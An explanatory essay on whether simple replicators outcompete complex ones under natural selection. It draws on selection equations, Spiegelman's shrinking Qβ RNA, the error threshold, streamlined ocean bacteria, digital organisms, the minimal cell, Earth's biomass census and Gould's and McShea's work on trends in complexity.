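# Would simple agents outcompete complex ones? The evolutionary arguments

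## What does it mean for simple agents to beat complex ones?

Natural selection is the process by which some types of organism become more common because they leave more descendants than others do. Biologists worked out the theory for plants and animals, but it applies to anything that multiplies by copying and passes on its features, including genes, viruses, strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) and computer programs that copy themselves. Some writers argue that the simplest competitors therefore win in the end when competition is open, because they copy faster and waste less than complex ones. If they are right, complex features such as eyes and brains, and activities such as hobbies, will last only until a simpler competitor appears.

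The prediction combines several claims that need different evidence, and "simple" and "beat" each have at least four meanings. Separating these claims and meanings requires a little selection theory.

### Replicators, variation and fitness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) starts with the example of a herd of deer. Faster deer escape predators more easily, so they tend to leave more fawns, and those fawns tend to be fast too. Over generations, the herd gets faster. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced this process to three conditions, which aren't specific to deer or even to living things: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who contribute more to later generations have offspring who tend to do the same.

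A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself with heritable variation, meaning that a copy sometimes differs from its original and passes the difference on to its own copies. The replicator need not do the copying itself; a gene relies on the cell around it, much as a document relies on a photocopier. The biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators from the "vehicles" that house them. For example, a deer is the vehicle for the genes that make it swift. "Agent" is a broader term that covers replicators, vehicles and artificial systems, provided they act on their surroundings and compete for resources.

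Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment. The rate matters because two types can leave the same number of offspring per parent, and one will still take over if it breeds in half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* credits this case to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The environment matters too, since a fast deer has no advantage where there are no predators and may well need more food to support its long legs.

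### Three forms of the claim

The simplest form of the claim is that a short replicator takes less time to copy than a long one, so if nothing else differs, it leaves more copies per hour. The standard example is viral RNA that lost most of its length in the biologist Sol Spiegelman's test tubes. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, described a digital example in which a population of self-copying programs produced a variant that had lost almost half its code and could therefore replicate almost twice as fast. The variant made up for the missing code by running its neighbours' code. The effect is this large only where copying takes up most of the life cycle. An animal that spends years growing up gains almost nothing if its cells copy their DNA slightly faster.

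A broader form of the claim is about upkeep. Every part of an agent takes resources to build, run and repair, and it is worth having only if it adds more to the agent's growth rate than it takes away. On this view, complex agents carry many parts that fail this test. Hardly anyone disputes that selection tends to remove useless parts. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, note that when an environment changes, organisms shed genes that have become meaningless in it. But the claim needs the much stronger premise that parts which still do something useful generally take more from the growth rate than they add.

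The remaining form is simplicity of goals. Two agents could have identical machinery, but one puts everything it earns into making more of itself while the other spends a tenth on music and friendship. If the first grows at 10% a year, the second grows at 9%. Philosophers and futurists who worry about the long-run future of minds, including Bostrom (2004) in *The Future of Human Evolution*, have mostly had something like this in mind.

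### The selection equation

All three forms rest on the same piece of arithmetic. Suppose that two types, A and B, grow exponentially at constant rates a and b. After a time t, type A numbers A₀ × e^(at) and type B numbers B₀ × e^(bt), where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. Divide one by the other and take the natural logarithm:

ln(A/B) = ln(A₀/B₀) + (a − b) × t

So the log of the ratio of the two types changes at a constant rate, equal to the difference between their growth rates. Biologists call this difference the selection coefficient. The derivation applies to anything that grows in this way. This version follows *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, which is about competing lines of tumour cells.

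How fast one type gains on another depends on the difference between their growth rates. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, complains that experimenters often use the ratio instead, which is misleading. A type growing at 0.11 per hour against a rival at 0.10 has a 10% higher rate, and a type growing at 1.01 against 1.00 has only a 1% higher rate, yet both gain on their rivals at the same speed because the difference is 0.01 per hour in each case.

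For types that reproduce in distinct generations, the factor by which each type multiplies per generation replaces its growth rate. If ω is A's factor divided by B's, the log of the ratio of A to B rises by ln ω every generation. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies this version to two strains of a bacterium that compete inside fruit-fly cells. If A starts as one individual in a million and has a 1% advantage per generation, then ω = 1.01 and the log of the ratio starts at about −13.8. It rises by ln 1.01, or about 0.00995, per generation, so it reaches zero, where A and B are equal in number, after just under 1,400 generations.

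After about 700 generations, half of that time, A is still only one in a thousand. Once A makes up half the population, it needs only about 460 more generations to reach 99%. The 1,400 generations take less than three weeks for a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes, and about 35,000 years for humans, at 25 years a generation.

An advantage far too small for anyone to notice is enough for one type of agent to outcompete another, provided that it lasts. The equation has no term for complexity, so whichever type grows faster wins. To conclude that simple agents win, someone must separately show that simplicity makes an agent grow faster.

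The result also rests on assumptions that real competitors often break, such as that they share a limiting resource. Without a shared limit, the faster type pulls ahead without harming the slower one. If two populations start at the same size and one doubles every year while the other triples, then after twenty years the slower one makes up only 0.03% of the total, even though it has grown about a million-fold.

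Another assumption is that growth rates stay constant. Chevin simulates two types that multiply by 1.09 and 1.08 per generation in an environment that can sustain the same number of either. The faster one gains at first, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the environment fills up. Growth rates can also swing from one generation to the next. The essay *Fruit of Preterition* points out that steady strategies can then beat fast ones that carry a high risk of extinction. A type that doubles in good years and falls to 40% of its numbers in bad ones shrinks by a fifth over each pair of good and bad years, even though its average multiplier is 1.2. A type that multiplies by 1.05 every year will outlast it.

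The equation also assumes that neither type's growth depends on the other. If each type does better when it is rare, each recovers whenever it falls behind, and the two can coexist indefinitely. Chance matters too, at least early on, because a lone mutant with a 1% advantage can easily die by accident before leaving any descendants.

### Four measures of complexity

Whether the simpler type has won depends on how we measure simplicity. The crudest measure is genome length, the number of chemical letters in an organism's DNA. Genome length affects copying time, but it is a poor guide to an organism's complexity, because genomes contain long stretches with no known function and the amount of such DNA varies enormously between species. Biologists call this mismatch between genome length and complexity the C-value paradox.

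One can instead count parts, such as genes, cell types or organs. This is closer to what most people mean by a complex animal and to what the resources needed for upkeep depend on, but the count varies greatly with what the biologist treats as a part.

Computer scientists have a stricter measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of the thing. A million repetitions of one letter score very low because a one-line program can produce them, while a million random letters score as high as any text of that length can. This makes the measure awkward for biology, where random letters are usually junk.

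Adami and colleagues propose measuring a genome's complexity by how much information it holds about its environment. They compare the same position across many members of an adapted population. If every individual has the same letter there, selection must be removing the alternatives, and the position counts as one full unit of information. If all four letters are equally common, the position makes no difference to survival and counts as zero. The total over all positions is approximately the genome's complexity; it isn't exact because the effect of one position can depend on another. Complexity in this sense depends on the environment. *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like disease, scores almost a million in the airways where it lives and close to zero nearly everywhere else, because it cannot survive there.

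The four measures can move independently. Take a microbe with a million letters of DNA, nearly all of them useful, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Genome length | Parts | Shortest description | Information about the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a million random letters that do nothing | Doubles | Same | Roughly doubles | Same |
| Add an exact second copy of the genome | Doubles | Doubles, counted in genes | Barely rises | About the same |
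| Move the microbe to a place where it cannot live | Same | Same | Same | Falls to almost zero |

Whether the simpler or the more complex agent wins a contest can depend on how complexity is measured. Adami and colleagues ran populations of self-copying programs in which every genome was exactly 100 instructions long. In one run, two successful types about 200 generations apart held an estimated 49 and 55 instructions' worth of information about their world, and the later type drove the earlier one extinct because it replicated faster. The two types were equally complex by length, but the winner was more complex by information. A single contest in a digital world whose designers rewarded computation with extra processing time can't show how often this happens in nature, but it does show that faster replication doesn't always mean less complexity. Unless a study uses its own measure, complexity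 is best defined as the amount of functional machinery or information an agent carries, so an agent that loses only junk doesn't become less complex.

### Simple goals and simple machinery

None of these measures applies to an agent's goals, and the literature makes it easy to confuse simple goals with simple machinery. A pure replicator is an agent whose only goal, or effective goal, is to make more copies of itself. The word "effective" covers things like RNA strands, which have no goals but, after enough selection, look as if they had this one. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) uses the term for Spiegelman's shrunken RNA, in which everything that did not help with copying had become a liability. In that case, the effective goal and the machinery are both about as simple as they could be.

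An agent with a simple goal need not have simple machinery. Bostrom imagines a future economy of minds running on computers, in which competition leads them to hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules for tasks such as arithmetic, language and managing assets. The outcome could be a vast colony of modules, far more intricate and intelligent than any organism alive today, that does nothing except compete and expand. Its goal would be simple, but it might need a great deal of machinery to overcome the obstacles to its growth, including rivals as capable as itself. Bostrom sets aside futures in which evolution erodes complexity, and worries instead about one that keeps getting more complex yet loses what people value.

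Spiegelman's RNA and Bostrom's colony are both pure replicators, but they have little else in common. Evidence that genomes shrink when survival gets easier supports the versions of the claim that concern copying time and upkeep. It doesn't directly support the version about goals, which could be true even if agents' machinery kept growing more complex indefinitely.

### Four ways to dominate

"Beat" is equally ambiguous. A type can dominate by numbers, which the selection equation tracks. It can dominate by biomass, the total weight of its living matter, without being the most numerous, since a single elephant outweighs an immense number of bacteria. It can dominate by exclusion, when its rivals disappear from the resource altogether, or by control, when it determines what happens to most of a resource even though others outnumber it.

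Bostrom similarly distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their shares of the population and its wealth steadily shrink. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster because of what the losers could otherwise have done with those resources. Others may find it tolerable. Someone who points to the number of bacteria on Earth has shown that bacteria dominate by one measure, but needs a further argument to show that they exclude or control more complex organisms.

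Critics of the claim most often make two replies. The first is that many of the leanest replicators are parasites, which are lean only because they use machinery built by more complex hosts, so they cannot replace those hosts without destroying their own means of copying. The second is that evolution proceeds by small changes, none of which can be an immediate disadvantage. A population can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design better than all those a small change away, and never reach a simpler design that would outcompete it.

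## When does selection favour the shortest replicator?

The clearest case of simplicity winning outright is the viral RNA that shrank in Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois. The result is solid, although popular accounts misreport it. How far it applies to competition elsewhere depends on what the experimenters supplied.

### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, a chain of units called nucleotides. Its genes encode its coat, the main part of the replicase (the enzyme that copies the RNA), and a protein that gets the virus into and out of the bacterium. In nature the virus needs all of these.

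Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to viral RNA if the only demand on it were "the Biblical injunction, multiply". They purified the copying enzyme, replicase, from infected bacteria and mixed it with the RNA and the four nucleotides. The tube contained nothing that could turn genes into proteins, so the genes had no effect except to make the RNA longer.

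After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the liquid into a fresh tube that held enzyme and letters but no RNA. They did this 74 times. The molecules that had made the most copies by the end of each interval dominated the next tube. To keep favouring the ones that finished first, they cut the interval to 15 minutes after the first 13 reactions, then to 10, then to 7, and then to 5 from the 53rd transfer onwards.

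After the fourth transfer, no more infectious RNA appeared. By the ninth, the group could find no molecules of the original size, and the rate of synthesis had jumped. Samples frozen along the way show that the RNA then shrank in a series of steps. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83% of its length.

The final variant multiplied about 15 times as fast as the full viral RNA. With the enzyme fully occupied, a tube seeded with the variant joined letters together 2.6 times as fast as a tube seeded with the original. Each finished copy also needed only 17% as many letters, so the number of new molecules per minute rose by a factor of

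2.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 15

If the enzyme had worked at the same speed as before, the shorter length would have made replication only about 5.9 times faster (1 ÷ 0.17). Mills and colleagues attributed the rest of the increase to the variant's working more efficiently with the enzyme, so even here selection favoured something besides shortness.

### Where the 218 figure comes from

Many retellings say that the RNA ended up 218 letters long. The journal article *Viruses and Evolution*, for example, says it fell from 4,217 letters to 218 in 74 generations. But the 74 were transfers, each involving several rounds of copying. Every transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so it had to double between three and four times per tube to make up for the dilution, or roughly 270 times in all.

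The length is wrong too. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) reported that the variant kept 550 of the original 3,600 letters. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* gives 470 out of 3,300. The figures may vary because Spiegelman's group estimated the variant's size from how far it travelled through a gel. The full genome is now known to have 4,217 letters (*The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*), and 550 is 13% of that.

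The number 218 seems to belong to a different molecule, not to what was left of the virus after 74 transfers. Kacian, Mills and colleagues (1972), in *A Replicating RNA Molecule Suitable for a Detailed Analysis of Extracellular Evolution*, wanted a replicating RNA short enough to sequence and isolated one with 218 nucleotides. Sumper and Luce (1975), in *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures*, count it among the RNAs that appear when replicase is in a solution of nucleotides with no RNA added. *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (1975) describes it the same way, under the name MDV-1 and with a slightly revised length of 220.

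Selection for fast copying can also lengthen RNAs that start out very short. Biebricher (2007) reports in *Mutation, Competition and Selection as Measured with Small RNA Molecules* that when the enzyme has no strand to copy, it joins letters at random, about 100,000 times more slowly than it copies an existing strand, until it happens to make one it can copy. The early products are mostly 25 to 40 letters long and copy poorly. As selection improved them over later transfers, they nearly always got longer, usually by duplicating part of their own sequence. The same selection shortened the long viral RNA, which suggests that the best length was somewhere in between.

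### The supplied enzyme

Biebricher recalls that some scientists scoffed at the 1967 experiment as "a search for the best carcass". The phrase fairly describes the RNA it produced, which could no longer make a virus. That RNA could lose its replicase gene only because the experimenters kept adding replicase. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (Ichihashi and Yomo, 2016) describes a DNA system that was also copied by outside enzymes. That DNA shrank too over 100 rounds, whereas RNA that had to encode its own copying enzyme could keep nearly all of its length.

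Even with free enzyme, the RNA couldn't shrink indefinitely, because it had to keep whatever features the replicase recognises and needs to finish a copy. Random fragments of the viral genome are as short as the evolved variants, but Mills and colleagues note that they can't complete copying.

Once the useless genes had gone, further selection changed the RNA without shortening it much. Levisohn and Spiegelman cut the supply of one of the four letters, C, to a hundredth of the normal amount. Under these conditions, an earlier variant doubled every 1.81 minutes, while a variant they had selected on scarce C doubled every 1.16 minutes. As far as they could measure, the new variant was no shorter and had no smaller a share of Cs, though either change would have reduced its need for C. They suspected that it folded differently and so helped the enzyme make better use of scarce letters. In line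 with this, it also did better than the earlier variant when any of the other three letters ran short.

Spiegelman's group also ran transfers with ethidium bromide, a dye that hampers RNA copying, and selection favoured resistance to the dye without making the RNA shorter. Ichihashi and Yomo report that after 25 rounds the RNA had changed at three letters and resisted the dye better than the original. According to Biebricher, the starting molecule was MDV-1, the 218-letter RNA in the popular story. One of the three mutations was already present in the population, and the others arose at the seventh and twelfth transfers.

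A hostile environment can also favour a shorter molecule. Sumper and Luce left replicase and letters to produce RNA from scratch in the presence of dyes such as ethidium bromide, and got resistant RNAs of only 90 to 100 letters, about half the usual length. These molecules needed the dye to copy at full speed, so removing it would have put them at a disadvantage. The design that copies fastest therefore depends on the solution.

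### The error threshold

Another advantage of short replicators is that they are copied with fewer mistakes when the error rate per letter is fixed. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that this error rate sets a maximum genome length, beyond which mutations destroy the genome's information faster than selection can restore it.

Suppose that the chance of miscopying any one letter is u, and that the genome has L letters. The chance that a copy is perfect is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Now suppose that the best sequence makes σ copies in the time its mutants make one. It can maintain itself only if its perfect copies alone keep pace with the mutants:

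σ × e^(−uL) > 1

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L < ln σ ÷ u

So the maximum length is roughly the natural log of the selective advantage, divided by the error rate per letter. For an advantage of 10 and an error rate of 1%, it is 2.30 ÷ 0.01, or about 230 letters. At that length only about one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage.

Better accuracy raises the limit far more than a bigger advantage does. Raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum, to 460 letters, while cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to 2,300. Biebricher puts the error rate for RNA between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, so with a tenfold advantage the limit would be between 2,300 and 23,000 letters, a range that includes the Qβ genome. Duim and Otto (2017) say in *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* that viruses copy their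 genomes very close to the threshold, which lets them produce as many variants as possible without losing their genetic information.

The formula simplifies by treating every mutation as equally harmful and ignoring the small chance that a later error will reverse an earlier one. Positions where mutations have no effect shouldn't count towards L, so a genome that contains them can be longer than the limit without losing any functional sequence.

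The threshold rules out genomes that are too long for their copying machinery, but it doesn't imply that the shortest of the remaining genomes will win. Shortness still helps a little below the limit. With a 1% error rate per letter, 61% of the copies of a 50-letter replicator are perfect, against 37% for a 100-letter one, so the longer replicator has to copy about 1.65 times as fast to produce perfect copies at the same rate. But a replicator can also raise the limit by evolving more accurate copying. Organisms with DNA genomes have done this with enzymes that check each new letter and others that repair mistakes afterwards. This extra machinery makes much longer genomes possible.

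### Streamlined bacteria in the ocean

A free-living bacterium has to make its own enzymes, so it can't shed genes as freely as Spiegelman's RNA did. Some have still evolved very small genomes. *Trophic Specialization Results in Genomic Reduction in Free-Living Marine Idiomarina Bacteria* gives the usual genome size for free-living bacteria as 3 to 6 million letters. The genomes of SAR11, a group of ocean bacteria, have only 1.4 to 1.6 million, yet SAR11 accounts for about a quarter of the cells in the sea, according to *Comparative and Phylogenomic Evidence That the Alphaproteobacterium HIMB59 Is Not a Member*. *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic ocean bacterium, also has a small genome.

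*Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* sets out the most popular explanation, streamlining. A cell uses a little material and energy to maintain a gene it doesn't need, so in nutrient-poor water a mutant that loses the gene grows very slightly faster. In a modest population, chance would outweigh this small advantage, a process called genetic drift. As a rule of thumb, selection prevails over drift when the advantage per generation is greater than one divided by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute offspring to the next generation. An advantage of one in ten million makes almost no difference in an effective population of a million but will usually decide the outcome in one of a billion, provided that the mutation arises often enough for some mutant lineage to survive its first few generations.

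A short genome saves bacteria materials more than time. Bacteria can divide faster than they copy their DNA, because they start the next round of copying before the last one has finished. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its genome, but in rich broth it can divide every 20 minutes. In the open ocean, a small cell's large surface for its volume helps it take up scarce nutrients. *Evolution in action* adds that small cells escape some of the predators that select their prey by size. On this account, a short genome results partly from selection for a small cell.

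*Prochlorococcus* now looks like a doubtful example. *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population* finds that its genome shrank when its effective population was unusually small, which is when selection for tiny savings should be weakest. The same paper suggests that selection may have played a larger role in SAR11. Those bacteria exchange DNA with one another far more often, which helps selection remove harmful mutations without also removing the useful genes beside them.

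Not every lineage in the open ocean has evolved a streamlined genome. *Genome-streamlined SAR202 bacteria are widely present and active in the euphotic ocean* classed only about 18% of 392 genomes from SAR202, another group of marine bacteria, as streamlined. The rest were larger, had a different chemical composition, or both. *Ecogenomics and functional biogeography of the Roseobacter group in the global oceans* reports that several Roseobacter lineages appear to have streamlined their genomes, while the genus *Planktomarina* seems to have expanded its genome.

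As *Natural variation in SAR11 marine bacterioplankton genomes inferred from metagenomic data* points out, streamlining in bacteria usually removes DNA that has no function, which doesn't count as a loss of complexity. But some lineages have also lost working parts. *The Passive Yet Successful Way of Planktonic Life* describes a freshwater bacterium whose ancestors probably had larger genomes and a broad diet. It now lives on a much narrower range of foods, a trade-off that benefits it as long as those foods remain available.

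### Short programs

With self-copying programs, experimenters can choose how much extra length slows copying. In Ray's digital world, Tierra, programs take turns on a processor. Shorter programs need fewer turns to copy themselves if every program gets the same number of steps per turn, but this advantage disappears if the number of steps grows in proportion to length.

Ray started Tierra with a program of 80 instructions. Where conditions favoured short programs, evolution produced a 22-instruction program that could still copy itself without help, nearly six times as fast as the original. The difference in length explains a factor of about 3.6, and the rest came from a more efficient copying routine, much as with the Qβ RNA. In another lineage, the copying loop came to copy three instructions on each pass instead of one, a technique human programmers also use, which took extra code but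 saved time.

Ofria, Adami and Collier (2003), in *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution*, used digital organisms to separate the pressures acting on genomes. One, which they call compression, is the pressure to save resources by shortening the code. Another is the pressure to acquire information that speeds up reproduction, which can lengthen the code. They also identify a pressure to encode information so that most mutations do no harm, because such genomes pass on their abilities more reliably.

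Compression and information conflict when a useful routine makes a program longer. Suppose that a 50-instruction program acquires a 10-instruction routine for a calculation, in a world that rewards calculations with extra processing time. If copying takes up the whole life cycle, the program now needs 20% more steps to reproduce, so it gains on its rivals only if the routine brings more than 20% extra processing time. Compression removes instructions whose benefit doesn't make up for the time they take to copy, but this is no reason to expect that few instructions will remain. The more complex program that won in the experiments by Adami and colleagues was never under compression, because genome length was fixed.

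### A cell with half its genes removed

Genetic engineers can remove hundreds of genes at once, rather than one mutation at a time as evolution does, and see how the organism does without them. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, and then stripped it down to little more than the genes it needs to grow in the laboratory. The minimal cell, JCVI-syn3B, has 493 genes, compared with 901 in the synthetic cell it came from.

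A shorter genome isn't always an advantage. *Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer et al., *Nature*, 2023) found that stripping the genome had cut the minimal cell's fitness by more than half, even though the cell had about half as much DNA to copy and lived in a rich medium that supplied most of its needs. Many of the missing genes weren't essential, but some of them must have helped growth more than carrying them slowed it.

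The researchers then let both cells evolve for 2,000 generations. The minimal cell regained all its lost fitness through mutations in its remaining genome. Measured by relative fitness, it adapted 39% faster than the full cell. This counts against the idea that a stripped-down organism is too fragile to improve. But the full cell had been evolving too, and its maximum growth rate had risen by a comparable amount, so the result doesn't show that the minimal cell had become the better competitor. The full cell also grew 80% larger over the experiment, while the minimal cell stayed the same size.

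### When shortness wins

The shortest replicator can win only if something else provides what its missing parts used to make. The viral RNA could do without its replicase gene because every transfer supplied fresh enzyme. Few replicators have such a supply. The minimal cell's medium provided nutrients but couldn't replace everything the deleted genes had done, and the cell grew more slowly without those genes.

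The environment also has to stay constant for long enough. A gene for digesting an occasional food or surviving a rare poison is only a burden until the food or poison appears. Selection can remove the gene in the meantime, because a benefit a thousand generations away doesn't help a lineage reproduce now. The shortest type can therefore take over and then fail when conditions change. How often this happens depends on how long the food or poison is absent compared with how long it takes to lose the gene.

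Finally, copying time has to limit how fast the replicators multiply, and it doesn't always do so, even in a test tube. While enzyme is plentiful, the RNA that copies fastest outgrows the others. Once RNA has occupied all the enzyme, Biebricher explains, selection favours the type that binds free enzyme fastest, even if it copies more slowly. In crowded, salty solutions, a new 135-letter RNA repeatedly outcompeted an 86-letter one called MNV-11.

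Biebricher also simulated competition between MNV-11 and MDV-1, which is more than twice as long. MNV-11 copies faster, so it takes most of the enzyme at first. Its growth then stalls as its strands pair into double strands, which the enzyme can't copy. MDV-1 keeps growing and displaces MNV-11 from most of the enzyme because it binds free enzyme more quickly. The two eventually settle into a stable mixture.

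## Do the simplest organisms dominate life on Earth?

If simple agents beat complex ones in the long run, we should see it in nearly four billion years of evolution. Bacteria appeared long before plants and animals, most of them reproduce much faster, and they still live almost everywhere. Whether they dominate depends on the measure, because the most numerous organisms don't make up the most weight.

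### Counting and weighing

The simplest organisms are by far the most numerous. The usual rough estimates are 10³¹ viruses and a few times 10³⁰ prokaryotes, the single-celled organisms without a nucleus (bacteria and archaea). Organisms large enough to see are a negligible share of the total number.

A different group dominates when organisms are ranked by weight. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each kingdom of life contains. It used carbon because, unlike total weight, the amount of carbon doesn't depend on how much water an organism holds. A gigaton is a billion tonnes, and a "10-fold" uncertainty means the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

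| Group | Carbon (gigatons) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold |
| Archaea | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists (mostly single cells with a nucleus) | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20-fold |

Plants make up about 80% of Earth's biomass, while viruses, the most numerous group, make up less than 0.04%. Among animals, nematode worms are the most numerous but account for only about 1% of the biomass.

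The figure for bacteria is uncertain. At the top of its range, bacteria would outweigh plants, though Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants have the most biomass at about 90%. A reassessment by Magnabosco and colleagues, also from 2018, would widen the plants' lead. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* gives their estimate for all prokaryotes as 23 to 31 gigatons.

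Plants outweigh bacteria even when the least active parts of both are excluded. Most of a tree is wood, which does very little. Most bacteria also do very little, since about 90% of their biomass is deep underground, where cells take from months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Without stems, trunks and these deep microbes, the census still has about 150 gigatons of roots and leaves, compared with 9 gigatons of bacteria.

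Which organisms dominate also depends on the place. Microbes make up about 70% of the biomass in the sea, and bacteria and archaea make up most of the biomass deep underground. Biomass also doesn't measure how much an organism produces. The ocean's photosynthesisers, most of them single cells that live for days, contain only about one gigaton of carbon, yet the ocean produces roughly as much new organic matter each year as the land does, forests included.

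Control is harder to measure. Humans contain about 0.06 gigatons of carbon, or 0.01% of the total in living things, but the census suggests that plant biomass has roughly halved since civilisation began and that wild mammal biomass has fallen to about a sixth of what it was. The case for microbes is also strong, since photosynthetic bacteria first filled the air with oxygen.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould claimed that bacteria dominate "on any possible, reasonable or fair criterion". *Evolution and complexity* (Miconi, 2008) quotes him with approval and adds that prokaryotes apparently outweigh all other life combined. The later census makes that very unlikely. Gould's claim holds for numbers, age and range of habitats, but probably not for biomass.

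### Gould's left wall

Gould's explanation for why complex organisms exist doesn't depend on biomass. In a 1994 article for Scientific American, he argued that life had to begin close to the minimum complexity a living thing can have, which he called the "left wall". The first organisms had almost no room to become simpler, so even if lineages changed at random, the complexity of the most complex organism alive would tend to increase over time.

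For example, imagine that sixteen lineages start at the minimum complexity. In each round, half the lineages at every level move up a step, and the other half move down a step or, if they are already at the minimum, stay there. After four rounds, six lineages are at the minimum, four are one step up, four are two steps up, one is three steps up and one is four steps up. The minimum is still the most common level, but the average has risen from zero to about 1.2 steps, even though complexity gives a lineage no advantage.

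Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, proposes that the most common level of complexity has never changed and never will. He points out that life was only single-celled for five-sixths of its history, which would be strange if evolution had a strong tendency towards complexity.

Random spread explains the existence of a few very complex organisms better than it explains the abundance of bacteria. With many more lineages and a hundred rounds, only about 8% would still be at minimum complexity. Gould says the bacterial peak has grown higher over time. For that to happen, bacteria must also have been good at surviving and multiplying as bacteria.

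### Passive and driven trends

McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, calls a trend passive if it results from unbiased change near a boundary, as in Gould's account, and driven if increases outnumber decreases throughout the group. A passive rise in complexity isn't evidence that complex organisms generally do better, but a driven one would suggest that something, possibly selection, favours complexity across many lineages.

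A trend can be passive even if selection pushes every lineage hard, some towards complexity and some away from it, as long as the pushes cancel out. Selection can even create the wall of minimum complexity, by eliminating anything simpler.

Biologists have several ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. If even the simplest members of a group become more complex as the group diversifies, the trend is probably driven, because unbiased change would have left some lineages simple. If the minimum complexity stays the same, the trend could be either kind, since a weak bias toward complexity can also leave a few lineages simple.

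Comparing ancestors with their descendants is a more direct way to test whether a trend is driven. If it is, increases in complexity should outnumber decreases. But the test only works if the ancestors start well above the minimum possible complexity. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex than it was, whether the trend is passive or driven.

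The shape of the distribution also helps distinguish passive trends from driven ones. A wall tends to produce a lopsided distribution, with most species near the minimum and a long tail of complex ones. Subgroups far from the wall should have roughly symmetrical distributions if the trend is passive, and distributions lopsided in the same direction as the whole group's if it is driven. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, used this idea to split a trend into passive and driven portions, rather than classifying it as entirely one or the other.

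McShea measures complexity by the number of different parts or interactions, whether or not they do anything useful, so a wrecked car can score as high as a working one. By this measure, backbones have become more complex, because a mammal's vertebrae vary considerably while a fish's are all much alike. To test for a bias toward complexity, he compared ancestors and descendants about 30 million years apart in five groups of mammals: squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins. Most comparisons showed no significant change, according to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, and decreases offset the few increases, which suggests that the trend is passive, meaning that it arises without such a bias.

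Other animals gave different results. Among aquatic arthropods, the group that includes crabs and shrimps, the minimum number of leg types rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. In corals, the share of genera that form colonies fell, so one kind of complexity declined. The maximum number of cell types in an animal has risen while the minimum has stayed the same, which fits either kind of trend. The cell counts are unreliable, because biologists have studied the cells of humans and other vertebrates far more closely than those of other animals. McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism".

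Stronger evidence for a driven trend came later, from crustaceans. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much each animal's limbs differed from one another. They found that limb complexity had risen in parallel in most of the group's major early branches. They describe the trend as "probably driven" and say such demonstrations are rare.

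The increase in the complexity of mammal backbones may not have been purely passive either. The Stephanie Pierce Lab at Harvard reports that it happened in leaps. These appear to coincide with increases in aerobic capacity (the ability to sustain hard exercise), first in cynodonts, extinct relatives of mammals, and later in a large group of placental mammals.

All these tests concern animals, which are a small part of life. Science 2.0's *Increased complexity* quotes Adamowicz's caution that the crustacean result applies to animals with bodies made of repeated units and doesn't describe the history of all life. Crustaceans can keep evolving more specialised limbs without bacteria becoming less abundant.

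### Selection in both directions

Miconi agrees with Gould that the overall trend is passive, but he argues that complex organisms could not have evolved without selection. Complex designs that work are extremely rare among all possible designs. A random search would occasionally find one, then lose it when the individual died. Selection preserves such a design, and a small change to it is much more likely to produce another working complex design than starting from scratch.

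Selection can also keep complexity down. It restricts a population to designs close to those it already has, and a new competitor can eliminate a moderately complex design before anything more complex evolves from it. Miconi therefore proposes that maximum complexity can keep rising only if more of the possible steps from the most complex living designs lead to successful designs at least as complex than to designs that would make the existing ones fail.

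Miconi imagines that a single unlucky step could lead evolution to "devastatingly efficient simple individuals", something like bacterial "gray goo", after which complexity might stop rising or even fall. So he accepts that simple agents could win in the way the claim predicts. But his condition depends on which designs evolution can reach at a given time, and checking it for a real species would require knowing how every neighbouring design would fare.

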